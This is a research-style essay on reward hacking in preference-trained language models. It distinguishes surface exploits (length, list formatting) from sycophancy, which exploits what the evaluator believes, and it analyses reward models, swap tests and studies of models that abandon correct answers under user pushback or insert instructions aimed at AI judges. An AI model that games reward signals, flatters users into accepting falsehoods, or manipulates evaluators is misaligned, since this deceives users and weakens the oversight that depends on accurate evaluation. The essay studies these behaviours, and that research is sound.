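# Exploits of output surface features and exploits of the evaluator's beliefs in preference-trained language models

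## Preference training, its artifacts, and the argument from past fixes

Preference training methods adjust a language model using comparisons between its answers. A person or another AI system picks the better of two answers to the same request, and training makes answers like it more likely. Developers use these methods where nobody can write a formula for a good answer, as with poems or advice. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits with making the release of ChatGPT a success.

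Preference training also produces language models that tend to write too much, break prose into needless lists, and agree with users who are mistaken, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers have had considerable success in reducing excess length and needless lists, but it is less clear whether that is a reason to expect the same for sycophancy. Anyone can measure the length of an answer, whereas the reward for agreeing depends on what the person judging the answer believes or wants to hear.

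### How preference training works

Practitioners call the model being trained the policy because it acts as a rule for producing responses to prompts. The evaluator is the person or model that scores those responses: a paid annotator, a user, an AI judge, or a reward model.

Training starts from a set of comparisons, each containing a prompt $x$, the evaluator's chosen response $y_c$, and the rejected response $y_r$. The chosen response only had to look better than the rejected one, and as Lambert points out, both may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that annotators work under time pressure and may reward confidence even in a wrong answer.

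Annotators cannot judge every response that the policy produces during training, so developers usually fit a reward model to stand in for them. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt and a response. The standard way to fit it uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that an evaluator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ as

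$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. To fit the model, developers adjust $r$ to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all comparisons, which pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones.

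The fitting uses annotators' choices but not their reasons. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several widely used reward models. When only one response had a list-like structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that could use only this feature would match that figure by scoring structured responses $\ln(0.655/0.345) \approx 0.64$ points higher, whether the annotators liked lists or the responses with lists happened to be better.

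In the last step, an optimization algorithm changes the policy so that its responses score higher, while a penalty holds it near its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the old one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old. A larger $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the old one to increase reward. In the ideal case, the solution multiplies the old probability of each response by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose that a policy uses lists in 30% of its responses, and that the 0.64-point lead for lists is the only difference in reward. The share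 of lists rises to 45% with $\beta = 1$ and to 91% with $\beta = 5$, so a mild preference among annotators can lead the policy to use lists in nearly all its responses.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. In over-optimization, as Lambert describes it, the reward usually keeps climbing during training while the real quality of the responses peaks and then declines. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, fit the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but they have the same weakness.

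Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy produces N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly. If 30% of a policy's responses contain lists and the reward model always scores those above the rest, then best-of-4 returns a list 76% of the time and best-of-16 almost always does.

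### Three artifacts

An artifact is an unwanted habit that post-training, the stage to which preference training belongs, introduces or strengthens because the habit raises the score.

Length bias is the simplest of these artifacts. Bharadwaj and colleagues compare a ten-word answer about the benefits of exercise with a 41-word version that names the same three benefits in heavier language, such as "muscular fortification" for stronger muscles. A reward model with length bias tends to score the longer version higher.

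List formatting works in much the same way. The claim that exercise is good for the heart, the bones and the mood can be written as one sentence or as a numbered list of the same three points.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of sycophancy in GPT-4. The model correctly answered that China was the largest rice producer in 2020. When the user expressed doubt and asked whether it was sure, without offering any evidence, the model apologized and changed its answer to India. In the same kind of test, Claude 1.3, an early Claude model, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

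Evaluators do favour some of these habits. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that in about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, preferred responses averaged 192 words and the others 160. Longer answers may contain more information, so this gap is weak evidence that users favour length itself. The researchers got better evidence by removing the list formatting from responses and leaving the rest unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the version with the list about 76% of the time.

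### The argument from past fixes

The hopeful view of sycophancy rests on an argument that is easy to state:

1. Length and formatting biases came from preference training.
2. Developers reduced them with cheap, targeted fixes.
3. Sycophancy is the same kind of artifact.
4. So sycophancy will probably yield to similar fixes.

The first premise is well supported. Lambert prints answers to the same question from two Tülu 3 models. The one without preference training wrote four plain paragraphs, while the preference-trained one used bold headings, numbered points and bullet lists, even though its developers had used a form of training that controls for length.

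The second premise is broadly right, but the fixes have sometimes overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. They found that some newer ones, trained on data curated to reduce length bias, now penalize long answers enough to rank a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

Several researchers accept something like the third premise. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) group verbosity, formatting tricks and sycophancy as feature-level exploitation, in which the policy amplifies traits that correlate with high scores without improving the answer. The evidence on human preferences fits this picture. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 features, then predicted the human choices from the labels. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among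 the most predictive features. However, no single feature moved the probability that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that probability. Preference training can still magnify a small effect like this, as in the example of the lists.

### The objection from dependence on beliefs

A critic can grant that all three habits have a common origin and still deny that they are the same kind of artifact in the sense that matters. The objection is an argument in its own right:

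1. How much sycophancy raises the score depends on what the evaluator believes.
2. A habit with that dependence is inherently harder to detect than one that shows in the output alone.
3. It is also inherently harder to penalize.
4. So the past success with length and formatting is a poor guide to sycophancy.

Some researchers who group the artifacts together distinguish between them when discussing remedies. Lambert traces sycophancy, verbosity and formatting habits to similar causes but calls the last two "easier to detect and mitigate in training". Wang and colleagues expect simple penalties to work on sycophancy expressed in stock phrases of agreement, but not when a model builds a case for the user's view and leaves out the evidence against it.

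The most direct comparison comes from Fein and colleagues, who tried one simple fix on several biases. For length, they computed the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for long and for concise correct answers, then removed the component along that direction before the model produced its score. In the reward model with the familiar bias toward longer answers, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on a benchmark not used to build the fix. For sycophancy, they put a wrong answer into the user's message, using only questions that the reward model otherwise got right. The five models favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The same type of fix could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without making the model worse in other ways, such as reducing agreement with right ones.

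Bharadwaj and colleagues found a different division among the artifacts when they gave reward models extra training on pairs in which the rejected response showed the unwanted feature. Disagreement with human judges fell by 3.4 percentage points for length, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure. The researchers attribute both increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had not previously favoured either feature more than people did. The sycophantic responses also relied on open flattery, such as praise for an "insightful question", which is about as visible in the text as a numbered list, so the result is little evidence about subtler agreement.

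### What makes a past case a good guide

Both arguments use old cases as evidence about a new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an analogical argument as one that infers a further similarity between two systems from agreed similarities. Forecasters reason similarly when they choose a reference class, a set of past cases whose outcomes they use to predict a new one. But every case belongs to many classes. For example, sycophancy is an artifact of preference training, and the record of fixing such artifacts is encouraging. It also tells people what they want to hear, and human institutions have long struggled with flattering advisers.

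A reference class fits when its members resemble the new case in the properties that determined the past outcomes. Suppose an antibiotic has cured nineteen of twenty patients with a cough and a fever, all of whom had bacterial infections. The next patient has the same symptoms and fell ill on the same ward, but has a virus. The record gives no reason to expect a cure, because the drug worked by killing bacteria. Cases that look different can still be a good basis for prediction. The revised entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of engineers who predict stresses in a planned structure from a model made of flowing fluid, which works because equations of the same form govern both systems.

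So the first thing to establish is why the fixes for length worked. At least three properties of length look relevant:

- A program can count words without knowing whether the answer is true.
- A researcher can change the length and hold correctness fixed. Fein and colleagues had a model stretch correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477.
- Padding rarely does the user any good, so a penalty on it costs little.

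Agreement differs at least on the last point, since agreeing with a user who is right is part of a good answer. A common origin in preference training is some evidence that similar fixes will work, but weaker evidence than the argument from past fixes suggests. Changing the comparisons that evaluators supply may well have similar effects on all the artifacts that enter through those comparisons, but a fix that subtracts points for a feature depends on whether anyone can measure that feature. The record of past fixes also covers only a handful of habits, and researchers used overlapping tools on them, so each success adds less evidence than an independent case would.

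### Harder at present and inherently harder

The objection is about which problems are inherently harder, but most of the evidence is about which are harder at present. A problem is harder at present if today's methods, data or evaluators handle it badly but better ones might not. It is inherently harder if it would remain harder however much the methods improved, as long as they used the same information.

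If the two kinds of exploit differ inherently, the difference would be in the information needed to detect them. A program can measure a response's length from the response alone. But two evaluators with opposite political views might send the same prompt and receive the same answer, which flatters only one of them. No program that sees only the prompt and the answer, however capable, can tell which one. This limit depends on the information supplied, since a developer could ask the evaluators for their views.

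If sycophancy is only harder to fix at present, the forecast based on past fixes may still come true, but later. Early attempts to correct for length also had problems. Fein and colleagues found that one simple method failed on five reward models, which supports the weaker claim that sycophancy is harder to fix at present. Their results do not show that hidden beliefs caused the failure, because the user's mistaken answer was in the prompt, where the reward model could read it.

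## Defining the two kinds of exploit

A definition of belief exploits must cover the evaluator's beliefs whether or not the prompt reveals them, but exclude exploits of response length. The factors that determine a score are a useful starting point.

### A score as quality plus a bonus

Suppose that an evaluator scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and let $b$ stand for what the evaluator believes or wants to hear about the subject. A simple way to write the score is

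$$s(x,y,b) = q(x,y) + f(y) + m(y,b).$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the response, the score it deserves. The bonus $f(y)$ depends only on the response, such as an extra half point for anything over 300 words. The bonus $m(y,b)$ depends on how well the response matches the evaluator's belief $b$. An artifact is a surface exploit if its extra reward comes from $f$, and a belief exploit if it comes from $m$.

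Credit counts as a bonus only if the response does not deserve it. If a user asks for a recipe without meat, the points a response gets for being vegetarian are part of $q$, not the bonus.

In their survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues use a similar quantity called the proxy gap, which is the true reward minus the reward used in training. Reversing its sign gives $f + m$. They write the gap as a function of only the prompt and the response, so it cannot account for an evaluator's belief that the prompt does not reveal.

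Adding the parts together is a simplification, since a long answer might please evaluators more when it also agrees with them. Even so, such sums describe real choices fairly well. The regression by Sharma and colleagues, which added the effects of the labelled features, correctly predicted 71.3% of human choices in held-out data, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter preference model.

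For a worked example, take a question whose true answer is A. An evaluator gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for a long one, and 1.2 for one that matches the evaluator's own belief. The scores are then:

| Response | Evaluator believes A | Evaluator believes B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short "A" | 2.2 | 1.0 | −1.2 |
| Long "A" | 2.7 | 1.5 | −1.2 |
| Short "B" | 0 | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| Long "B" | 0.5 | 1.7 | +1.2 |

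When the evaluator's belief changes from A to B, the score of the short answer "B" rises from 0 to 1.2, although its text is the same. The long version of each answer gets a length bonus of 0.5 over the short version, whatever the evaluator believes.

Each bonus can also mask the effect of the other. An evaluator who believes B scores the long correct answer (1.5) above the short wrong one (1.2). If a developer removed only the length bonus, the correct answer would fall to 1.0 and score below the wrong one.

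### The swap test

The last column of the table is an example of a swap test, which changes the belief and keeps everything else fixed. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$s(x,y,b') - s(x,y,b) = m(y,b') - m(y,b).$$

The quality and the length bonus cancel, so a researcher can run the test without knowing the true answer. The choice of response matters because an answer of "C" would score 0 under both beliefs, and a researcher who tried only that response would miss the belief's effect on the score. A nonzero result shows that the score depends on the belief, but to call that an exploit, the researcher must also judge that the belief has no bearing on quality.

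The idea behind the test is counterfactual invariance, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply to reward models. A reward model $r$ is invariant to a factor $Z$ if

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

where $T(z)$ is the prompt and response as they would have been if the factor had taken the value $z$. The factor could be length or a belief. To vary the length, a researcher has to rewrite the response, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues note how hard it is to produce a 50-word counterpart of a 100-word answer. To vary an evaluator's private belief, the researcher can leave the response exactly as it is. A belief stated in the prompt falls in between, because changing it means editing the prompt, and a response that opens with "You're right" may then no longer fit.

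Without such pairs, Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained for a weaker property, that scores have similar distributions across groups of responses with different lengths. A reward model could have this property and still fail the full test, for example by favouring longer responses on some prompts and penalizing them on others. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also checks invariance by groups, and reports that its reward model's average score varied across length groups with a standard deviation of only 0.03.

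A test of a belief exploit can easily turn into a test of a surface exploit. In the sycophancy experiment by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, the user always suggested the correct answer. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen response in 80% of pairs and to the start of the rejected response in the other 20%. Nothing in the data separated agreement from correctness, and a program could detect the added phrase with a text search, so the experiment planted a surface exploit by the definitions above.

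Researchers can also apply the swap test to the policy, by changing the user's belief and checking whether the answer changes. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) includes this test in its definition of sycophancy, so agreement is not sycophantic if the model would have given the same answer without the stated belief. Models often fail such tests. In *BrokenMath* (2025), a model tried to prove the negations of false theorems in 97.7% of cases when asked to, but it also tried to prove the false versions when asked to.

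### Stated, implied and unstated beliefs

An outside observer can compute more of $m$ when the prompt reveals more about $b$. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia give "I believe climate change is a hoax" as an example of an explicit stance. Here the prompt fixes the belief, so the bonus depends only on the prompt and the response, which a program can read. They define a score $A(x,y)$ between 0 and 1 for how strongly a response endorses the stance in the prompt, whether or not the stance is true. A policy's sycophancy is its average $A$ over prompts with a false stance. In the worked example, if the evaluator is the user and has stated a belief, $m = 1.2 \times A$.

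Their second example is the question "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" The user doesn't state an opinion, but most readers could guess it. A conversation can also reveal a stance over several messages. For such implied beliefs, an observer can calculate only an expected bonus. If the prompt makes it 80% likely that the evaluator believes B, the expected bonus for answering "B" is 0.96.

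Language models make guesses of this kind too. *Social Priors* (2026) compared a model's assumptions about the user with how validating its replies were, across 300 requests for advice. The two correlated at 0.31, so the assumptions accounted for about a tenth of the variation in validation.

A belief is unstated if reading the prompt does not change the probability that the evaluator holds it. If half the evaluators believe A and half believe B, the best prediction of the bonus for "B" is 0.6, which is wrong by 0.6 for every evaluator. The boundary between unstated and implied beliefs depends on what the prompt contains, and a capable reader may find clues that a weaker one misses.

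### Beliefs that every evaluator shares

Now suppose that every evaluator believes B. Since $b$ is then constant, the bonus $m(y,b)$ reduces to a function of the response alone. Any response that gives "B" gets 1.2 extra points, just as any long response gets 0.5. No analysis of the scores could show that only the first bonus depends on a belief, because the data contain no evaluator with a different belief.

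The swap test therefore needs evaluators whose beliefs differ. Developers can recruit experts who know the answer, or show the answer to some annotators before they judge. Among those who learn that the answer is A, the score of the short answer "B" falls from 1.2 to 0, while the length bonus stays at 0.5. An artifact is a belief exploit if its reward would change if the evaluators' belief did, even if all current evaluators share that belief.

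Partial agreement has milder effects. If a share $p$ of evaluators believe B, the short correct answer leads the short wrong one on average by

$$1 + 1.2(1-p) - 1.2p = 2.2 - 2.4p.$$

The correct answer scores higher on average until about 92% of the evaluators believe B. In this example, a mistake that half of them make has no effect on the average, because those who believe A reward the correct answer by the same amount. No opposing rewards cancel a shared error, meaning a false belief that the evaluators hold and so cannot mark as wrong.

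A program could easily detect answers of "B", but somebody first has to suspect that B is wrong.

### Whose belief it is

The belief in $m$ may belong to the user who wrote the prompt, the annotator who compares the responses, a reward model, or an AI judge. For a reward model or a judge, "belief" is shorthand for the answer it scores highest when nobody has suggested one.

The evaluator's beliefs can differ from the user's. In the sycophancy test by Fein and colleagues, the reward model's own "belief" was correct, and the extra reward came from matching the user's belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia draw a similar distinction for human annotators. An annotator may prefer a response that supports the user while knowing the user is wrong, perhaps because it seems kinder. Or the annotator may share the user's mistake and prefer the response that looks correct. Shapira and colleagues call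 this second case self-agreement.

A researcher could separate these motives by varying the user's and the annotator's beliefs independently, so that some annotators agree with the user and others do not. This is impossible when people judge answers to their own questions, because the user and the annotator are the same person. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that rewards are more sycophantic when users act as their own annotators.

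Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, provide some relevant data. They had a language model grade how far responses in three sets of human comparisons validated the user's claims. For each set they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more validating and subtracted the share in which it was less so:

- In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, the difference was 8.6 percentage points.
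- In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset whose annotators choose as if they had written the request, it was 10.6 points.
- In Community Alignment, where annotators from five countries took part in a study of diverse values, it was 1.5 points.

The overall figures do not support the conjecture, since the largest difference is not in Chatbot Arena. The figures for invalid claims about moral or personal matters fit it better: 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the comparison is much weaker than a swap test. Still, it suggests that the size of the agreement bonus depends on which people developers ask and what role they give those people.

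An AI judge's bonus for agreement may come from its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a judge told to value supportiveness or social harmony may turn those values into grading criteria that reward deference. Such a judge could favour agreement with a claim that it would mark as false if asked directly.

### What the reward depends on and what the policy has learned

A reward can depend on an evaluator's belief without giving the policy access to that belief, and the policy can earn the same bonus through more than one behavior. It might predict what the evaluator will approve of, or it might give too much weight to any claim in the prompt. Either behavior would change the answer when the user's stated belief changes, so the swap test alone cannot distinguish them.

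Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, on multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly, adding a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models adopted the claim far more often when it was attributed to a credible source, such as an expert, than when it came from the user. They also followed an unsupported claim more often from the user than from a neutral third party, so the user's identity still had some influence. *BASIL* (2025) measures the effect of the user's identity with a similar comparison between no belief, a third party's belief and the user's belief.

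In a further experiment, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases, which is evidence against the idea that the models were adjusting their answers to please the reader. It is weaker evidence about how the models acquired this behavior, because rewards for agreeing with users could have taught them to accept assertions in general, whoever the reader was. The researchers also told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness counted, which may have reduced any effect of the audience.

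*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) finds that the model components that respond to a user's stated opinion do so across different prompt formats, but that pushback without any content involves a separate mechanism. For example, "I think it's B" and "Are you sure?" may both produce a wrong answer, but through different mechanisms.

Conversely, exploits that differ by definition may have similar representations inside a model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a finding by Beigi and colleagues that length and sycophancy exploits occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's internal representations. A detector trained on one also detected the other, and a policy optimized to exploit only one of them increased both.

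Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, found something similar when they compared directions in reward models' internal activations. In one small reward model, they estimated one direction from pairs in which the model wrongly preferred reasoning slanted toward the user's favoured outcome, and another from the contrast between long, elaborate responses and short ones. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. The slanted responses were no longer than the originals, so the overlap seems to involve style more than length. However, the estimate used only ten pairs, and the average similarity across all the exploits and eight reward models they examined was 0.40.

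This kind of overlap supports the argument from past fixes, because fixing a shared mechanism could reduce both exploits. But Fein and colleagues classify biases by whether a simple linear edit removes them, and they put length and sycophancy in different groups, which weighs against the argument.

### Three published classifications

Published classifications disagree about whether sycophancy belongs with length. Part of the reason is that they sort by different things.

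Wang, Tian and colleagues sort exploits into four levels by what the policy takes advantage of. The feature level includes both sycophancy and verbosity. The evaluator level covers policies that manipulate the evaluator itself, for instance by exploiting its blind spots or concealing errors from it. The other two levels cover shortcuts in reasoning and tampering with the environment, such as rewriting a software test.

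This arrangement assumes that a policy can amplify agreement without any model of the evaluator. That is plausible for stated beliefs, which a policy can repeat, but less plausible for implied ones. The survey itself reports a finding by Pandey and colleagues that larger models are more sycophantic because they are better at inferring a user's leanings. The arrangement also splits belief exploits between two levels, placing agreement with a user's stated mistake at the feature level and exploitation of a judge's blind spot at the evaluator level.

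*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) puts style exploits and sycophancy in separate categories. Its benchmark for detecting exploits combines eleven datasets into 92,761 entries and sorts them into six categories by the type and target of the behaviour. One category, "output style gaming", covers features such as length, formatting and keyword density. Another, "sycophancy", covers agreement with the user's stated opinion or framing regardless of the facts.

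The benchmark assumes that a transcript contains enough information to tell whether an exploit took place. This assumption holds for stated beliefs and many implied ones, but not for beliefs that are neither stated nor implied. The benchmark's sycophancy examples also come only from multiple-choice questions. The best detectors classified about 95% of the open-ended style examples correctly, but the main evaluation contained no sycophancy examples for comparison.

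The benchmark that accompanies *HARVE* also separates style from sycophancy. It contains 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a flawed one, and sorts the flaws into five categories and 13 subcategories. For the legal and professional questions, Liu and colleagues kept each flawed response about as long as the good one, so that a preference for length could not explain the results.

Its sycophantic category rests on the assumption that seeming helpful at the expense of accuracy is a single kind of flaw. The category has three subcategories: reasoning slanted toward the outcome the user wants, legal disclaimers in place of an answer, and the removal of hedges such as "likely". Only the slanted reasoning depends on what the user wants. A program could look for disclaimers or missing hedges without knowing anything about the user, so taking advantage of a fixed bonus for either would be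 a surface exploit. Reward models' accuracy also differs across the three. The reward model GRM-Llama-3.2 scored the good response higher in 99% of the pairs with disclaimers, 74% of those with slanted reasoning, and only 21% of those with missing hedges.

The surface mimicry category has the opposite problem, because it includes responses that cite invented court cases. A program can detect a citation, but an invented one earns credit only if the evaluator believes the case exists. An evaluator who looked up the case would withdraw the credit, even though the response had not changed.

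## Cases that are hard to classify

Padding an answer is clearly a surface exploit and repeating the user's politics a belief exploit, but many other habits are harder to classify, even with the swap test.

### Seven borderline habits

Praise such as "Great question!" is a surface exploit because it earns the same bonus whatever the user believes. "You're absolutely right" is also a surface exploit by itself, although it seems to depend on a belief, because it would fit equally well if the user had claimed the opposite. It becomes part of a belief exploit when the rest of the answer adopts the user's claim, or when an annotator rewards it only for claims that the annotator accepts. A researcher can check by putting the phrase before a correction of the user's claim. If the score still rises, the evaluator is rewarding the words themselves. Debiasing studies that use a fixed phrase can measure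 only this effect.

Praise and agreement may also have different causes inside a model. In each of two small open models, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad set to zero 1,000 weights that supported agreement with users' false claims. The models then agreed with such claims less often, but the researchers found no consistent evidence that excessive praise of users' work relied on the same mechanism.

A confident tone is also a surface exploit, though its reward varies more between evaluators. Liu and colleagues tested eight reward models, and the share of pairs in which the properly hedged answer scored higher ranged from 21% to 77%. Human annotators probably reward confidence more when they cannot check the claim than when they know the answer. But an annotator with no opinion would give a confident "A" the same credit as a confident "B", so the response does not have to match anything the annotator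 believes to earn that credit.

The same reasoning applies to jargon. "Myocardial infarction" may impress a layperson and is ordinary language to a cardiologist, but a program with a word list can find it whoever the evaluator is. Bharadwaj and colleagues mention a related bias from earlier work, a preference for familiar knowledge. A model that earned reward by repeating what evaluators had already learned would be exploiting their beliefs, since evaluators who had learned something different would reward a different answer.

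The swap test cannot distinguish vagueness from a surface feature such as length. Suppose a user asks whether a tax cut raised wages and the model replies that the effects "depend on the circumstances". Supporters and opponents of the tax cut can both read this as consistent with their view. If each side gives it 0.6 points, switching the evaluator's belief from one side to the other does not change the reward. Testing evaluators with no opinion would distinguish vagueness from length, because they have no view for the answer to match. As long as every evaluator holds one view or the other, vagueness is a surface exploit, since a program can compute its reward without knowing which side the evaluator is on. Vagueness is also a safe choice for a policy that cannot tell which side the evaluator is on. If evaluators are evenly divided and reward a match with 1.2 points and a mismatch with none,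 taking a side earns 0.6 on average, while the vague answer earns 0.6 every time.

Vague wording is poor evidence that a model is catering to the user. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, adjusted models' internal activations to strengthen particular assumptions about the user. Strengthening assumptions such as a desire for validation made answers less direct, as they had predicted, but so did strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity.

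Invented citations are belief exploits when evaluators believe they are real, but they can be detected by checking a register of real sources, without guessing about the evaluator or closely reading the style. A reward model that cannot consult a register may reward anything that looks like a citation, in which case the exploit is a surface one. Comparing real and invented citations in the same format would distinguish these cases. The reward models that Liu and colleagues tested preferred the sound response in 55% to 90% of pairs in the category of fake or unsupported authority.

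Adjusting an answer to the user's inferred identity is the clearest belief exploit of the seven cases. A model might defend gun ownership to a user who mentions living on a farm, and the reward then depends on whether that user agrees. Some adjustments deserve the reward, such as using simpler words for a child. It is also uncertain how much models use such cues. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that a simple statement of opinion made all seven tested models more likely to agree, but that the user's level of expertise had no significant effect. The models' internal representations of users with different expertise largely overlapped. This result covers only expertise, and cues about politics or religion might have more influence.

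Text written to please an AI judge can exploit surface features or the judge's beliefs. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe policies that use tailored formatting or insert instructions to the judge. Both are surface exploits, because they are visible in the output and could work whatever the judge's view of the subject. Repeating a mistaken answer that the judge favours is a belief exploit. A developer can run the swap test more easily on an AI judge than on a person, because the same judge can score the same response many times under different instructions without earlier attempts affecting the score.

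### Whether every exploit works through a belief

The strongest objection to the distinction is that length bias also depends on a belief. Wang, Tian and colleagues suggest that people who struggle to evaluate a complex answer may prefer a long one because length seems to indicate thoroughness. If they stopped believing this, the preference would disappear. On this view, length bias is a belief exploit that developers have already learned to reduce, so the past fixes would be good evidence about sycophancy after all.

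One reply is that nearly everyone shares the belief about length, while people disagree about politics or medicine. Only agreement would then require the policy to track differences between evaluators. To test this, let $m(y,b)$ include any bonus that depends on a belief, even a belief about length. The value of tracking is

$$T = \mathbb{E}_b\big[\max_y m(y,b)\big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}_b\big[m(y,b)\big].$$

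The first term is the average bonus of a policy that knows each evaluator's belief and gives the response that suits it. The second is the best average bonus that a policy can earn by giving everyone the same response. Suppose that evaluators give 0.5 points for the length they prefer and 1.2 for the answer they believe:

| Evaluators | Same response for all | Response suited to each | Value of tracking |
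|---|---|---|---|
| 90% prefer long answers | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Half believe A, half believe B | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 90% believe B | 1.08 | 1.20 | 0.12 |
| All believe B | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 |

The reply works when evaluators are evenly divided. But when 90% of them believe B, tracking is worth a tenth of the full bonus, the same proportion as for length. When all of them believe B, tracking is worth nothing, even though they are rewarding an error that none of them can see. Preferences about length also vary, as Fein and colleagues found among reward models. Variation between evaluators therefore explains why some belief exploits are hard for a policy to learn, but it does not distinguish belief exploits from surface exploits.

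A better way to separate the two kinds of exploit is by what the evaluator's belief is about. "Longer answers are more thorough" is a belief about answers in general, while "India grows the most rice" is a belief about the subject of one question. The definition of a belief exploit covers only beliefs about the subject, so it excludes length. This distinction is useful in practice because a developer who learns that evaluators overrate length can apply one correction to almost every prompt. Learning that evaluators are wrong about rice doesn't show whether they are wrong about wheat, and correcting all such errors requires the right answer to every question.

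The distinction between the two kinds of exploit is also unclear in some cases. If annotators trust anything described as a natural remedy, that is a belief about a subject, but it biases their ratings in the same direction across thousands of medical prompts. A developer who noticed the pattern could correct much of it at once.

### Agreement without a model of the evaluator

The opposite objection is that agreement may not involve the evaluator. Text that expresses a view is often followed by text that shares it, as when supporters of a cause reply to one another. A base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, could therefore agree with a user because agreement is a likely continuation. The model would then be responding to the words of the prompt, and its tendency to agree would not have originated in preference training.

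Early evidence conflicted on whether language models are sycophantic before preference training. According to Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. A later rerun of one of those tests on OpenAI's base models found little or no sycophancy.

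Yao and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement in 13 model versions from five families. They put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question. They measured the model's original lead, which is the log-odds by which it favoured its own answer over B, and the push, which is the amount by which the sentence reduced that lead. A model that gives its answer 88% and B 12% has a lead of about 2. A push of 1 reduces the 88% to 73%, so the model moves toward the user without changing its answer, and a count of changed answers would miss this.

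Every base model moved toward the suggested answer. Much of this shift did not depend on anyone's opinion, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" produced at least half the shift that a professor's endorsement did. That fits the continuation explanation well. But the base models also gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong. The researchers checked ten such comparisons on four datasets, and the base and released models agreed in direction in 196 of 200 cases.

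Giving in to an objection had a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could take this test mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. A tendency to continue the user's line of thought does not explain this well, because the base models also had that tendency but mostly kept their answers.

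*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents stronger evidence against the continuation explanation. The study used seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's wrong suggestion and incorrectly labelled examples. Four of five base models changed from a right answer to the suggested wrong one less than 5% as often as their assistant versions did. For Llama-3.1-8B, the base model did so 11 times and the assistant version about 5,950 times. These are totals, not rates, so the difference may partly reflect base models answering fewer questions correctly to begin with. By contrast, Yao and colleagues found that when the suggestion came before the question, released models changed their answers less often than base models, because training had made their original leads larger.

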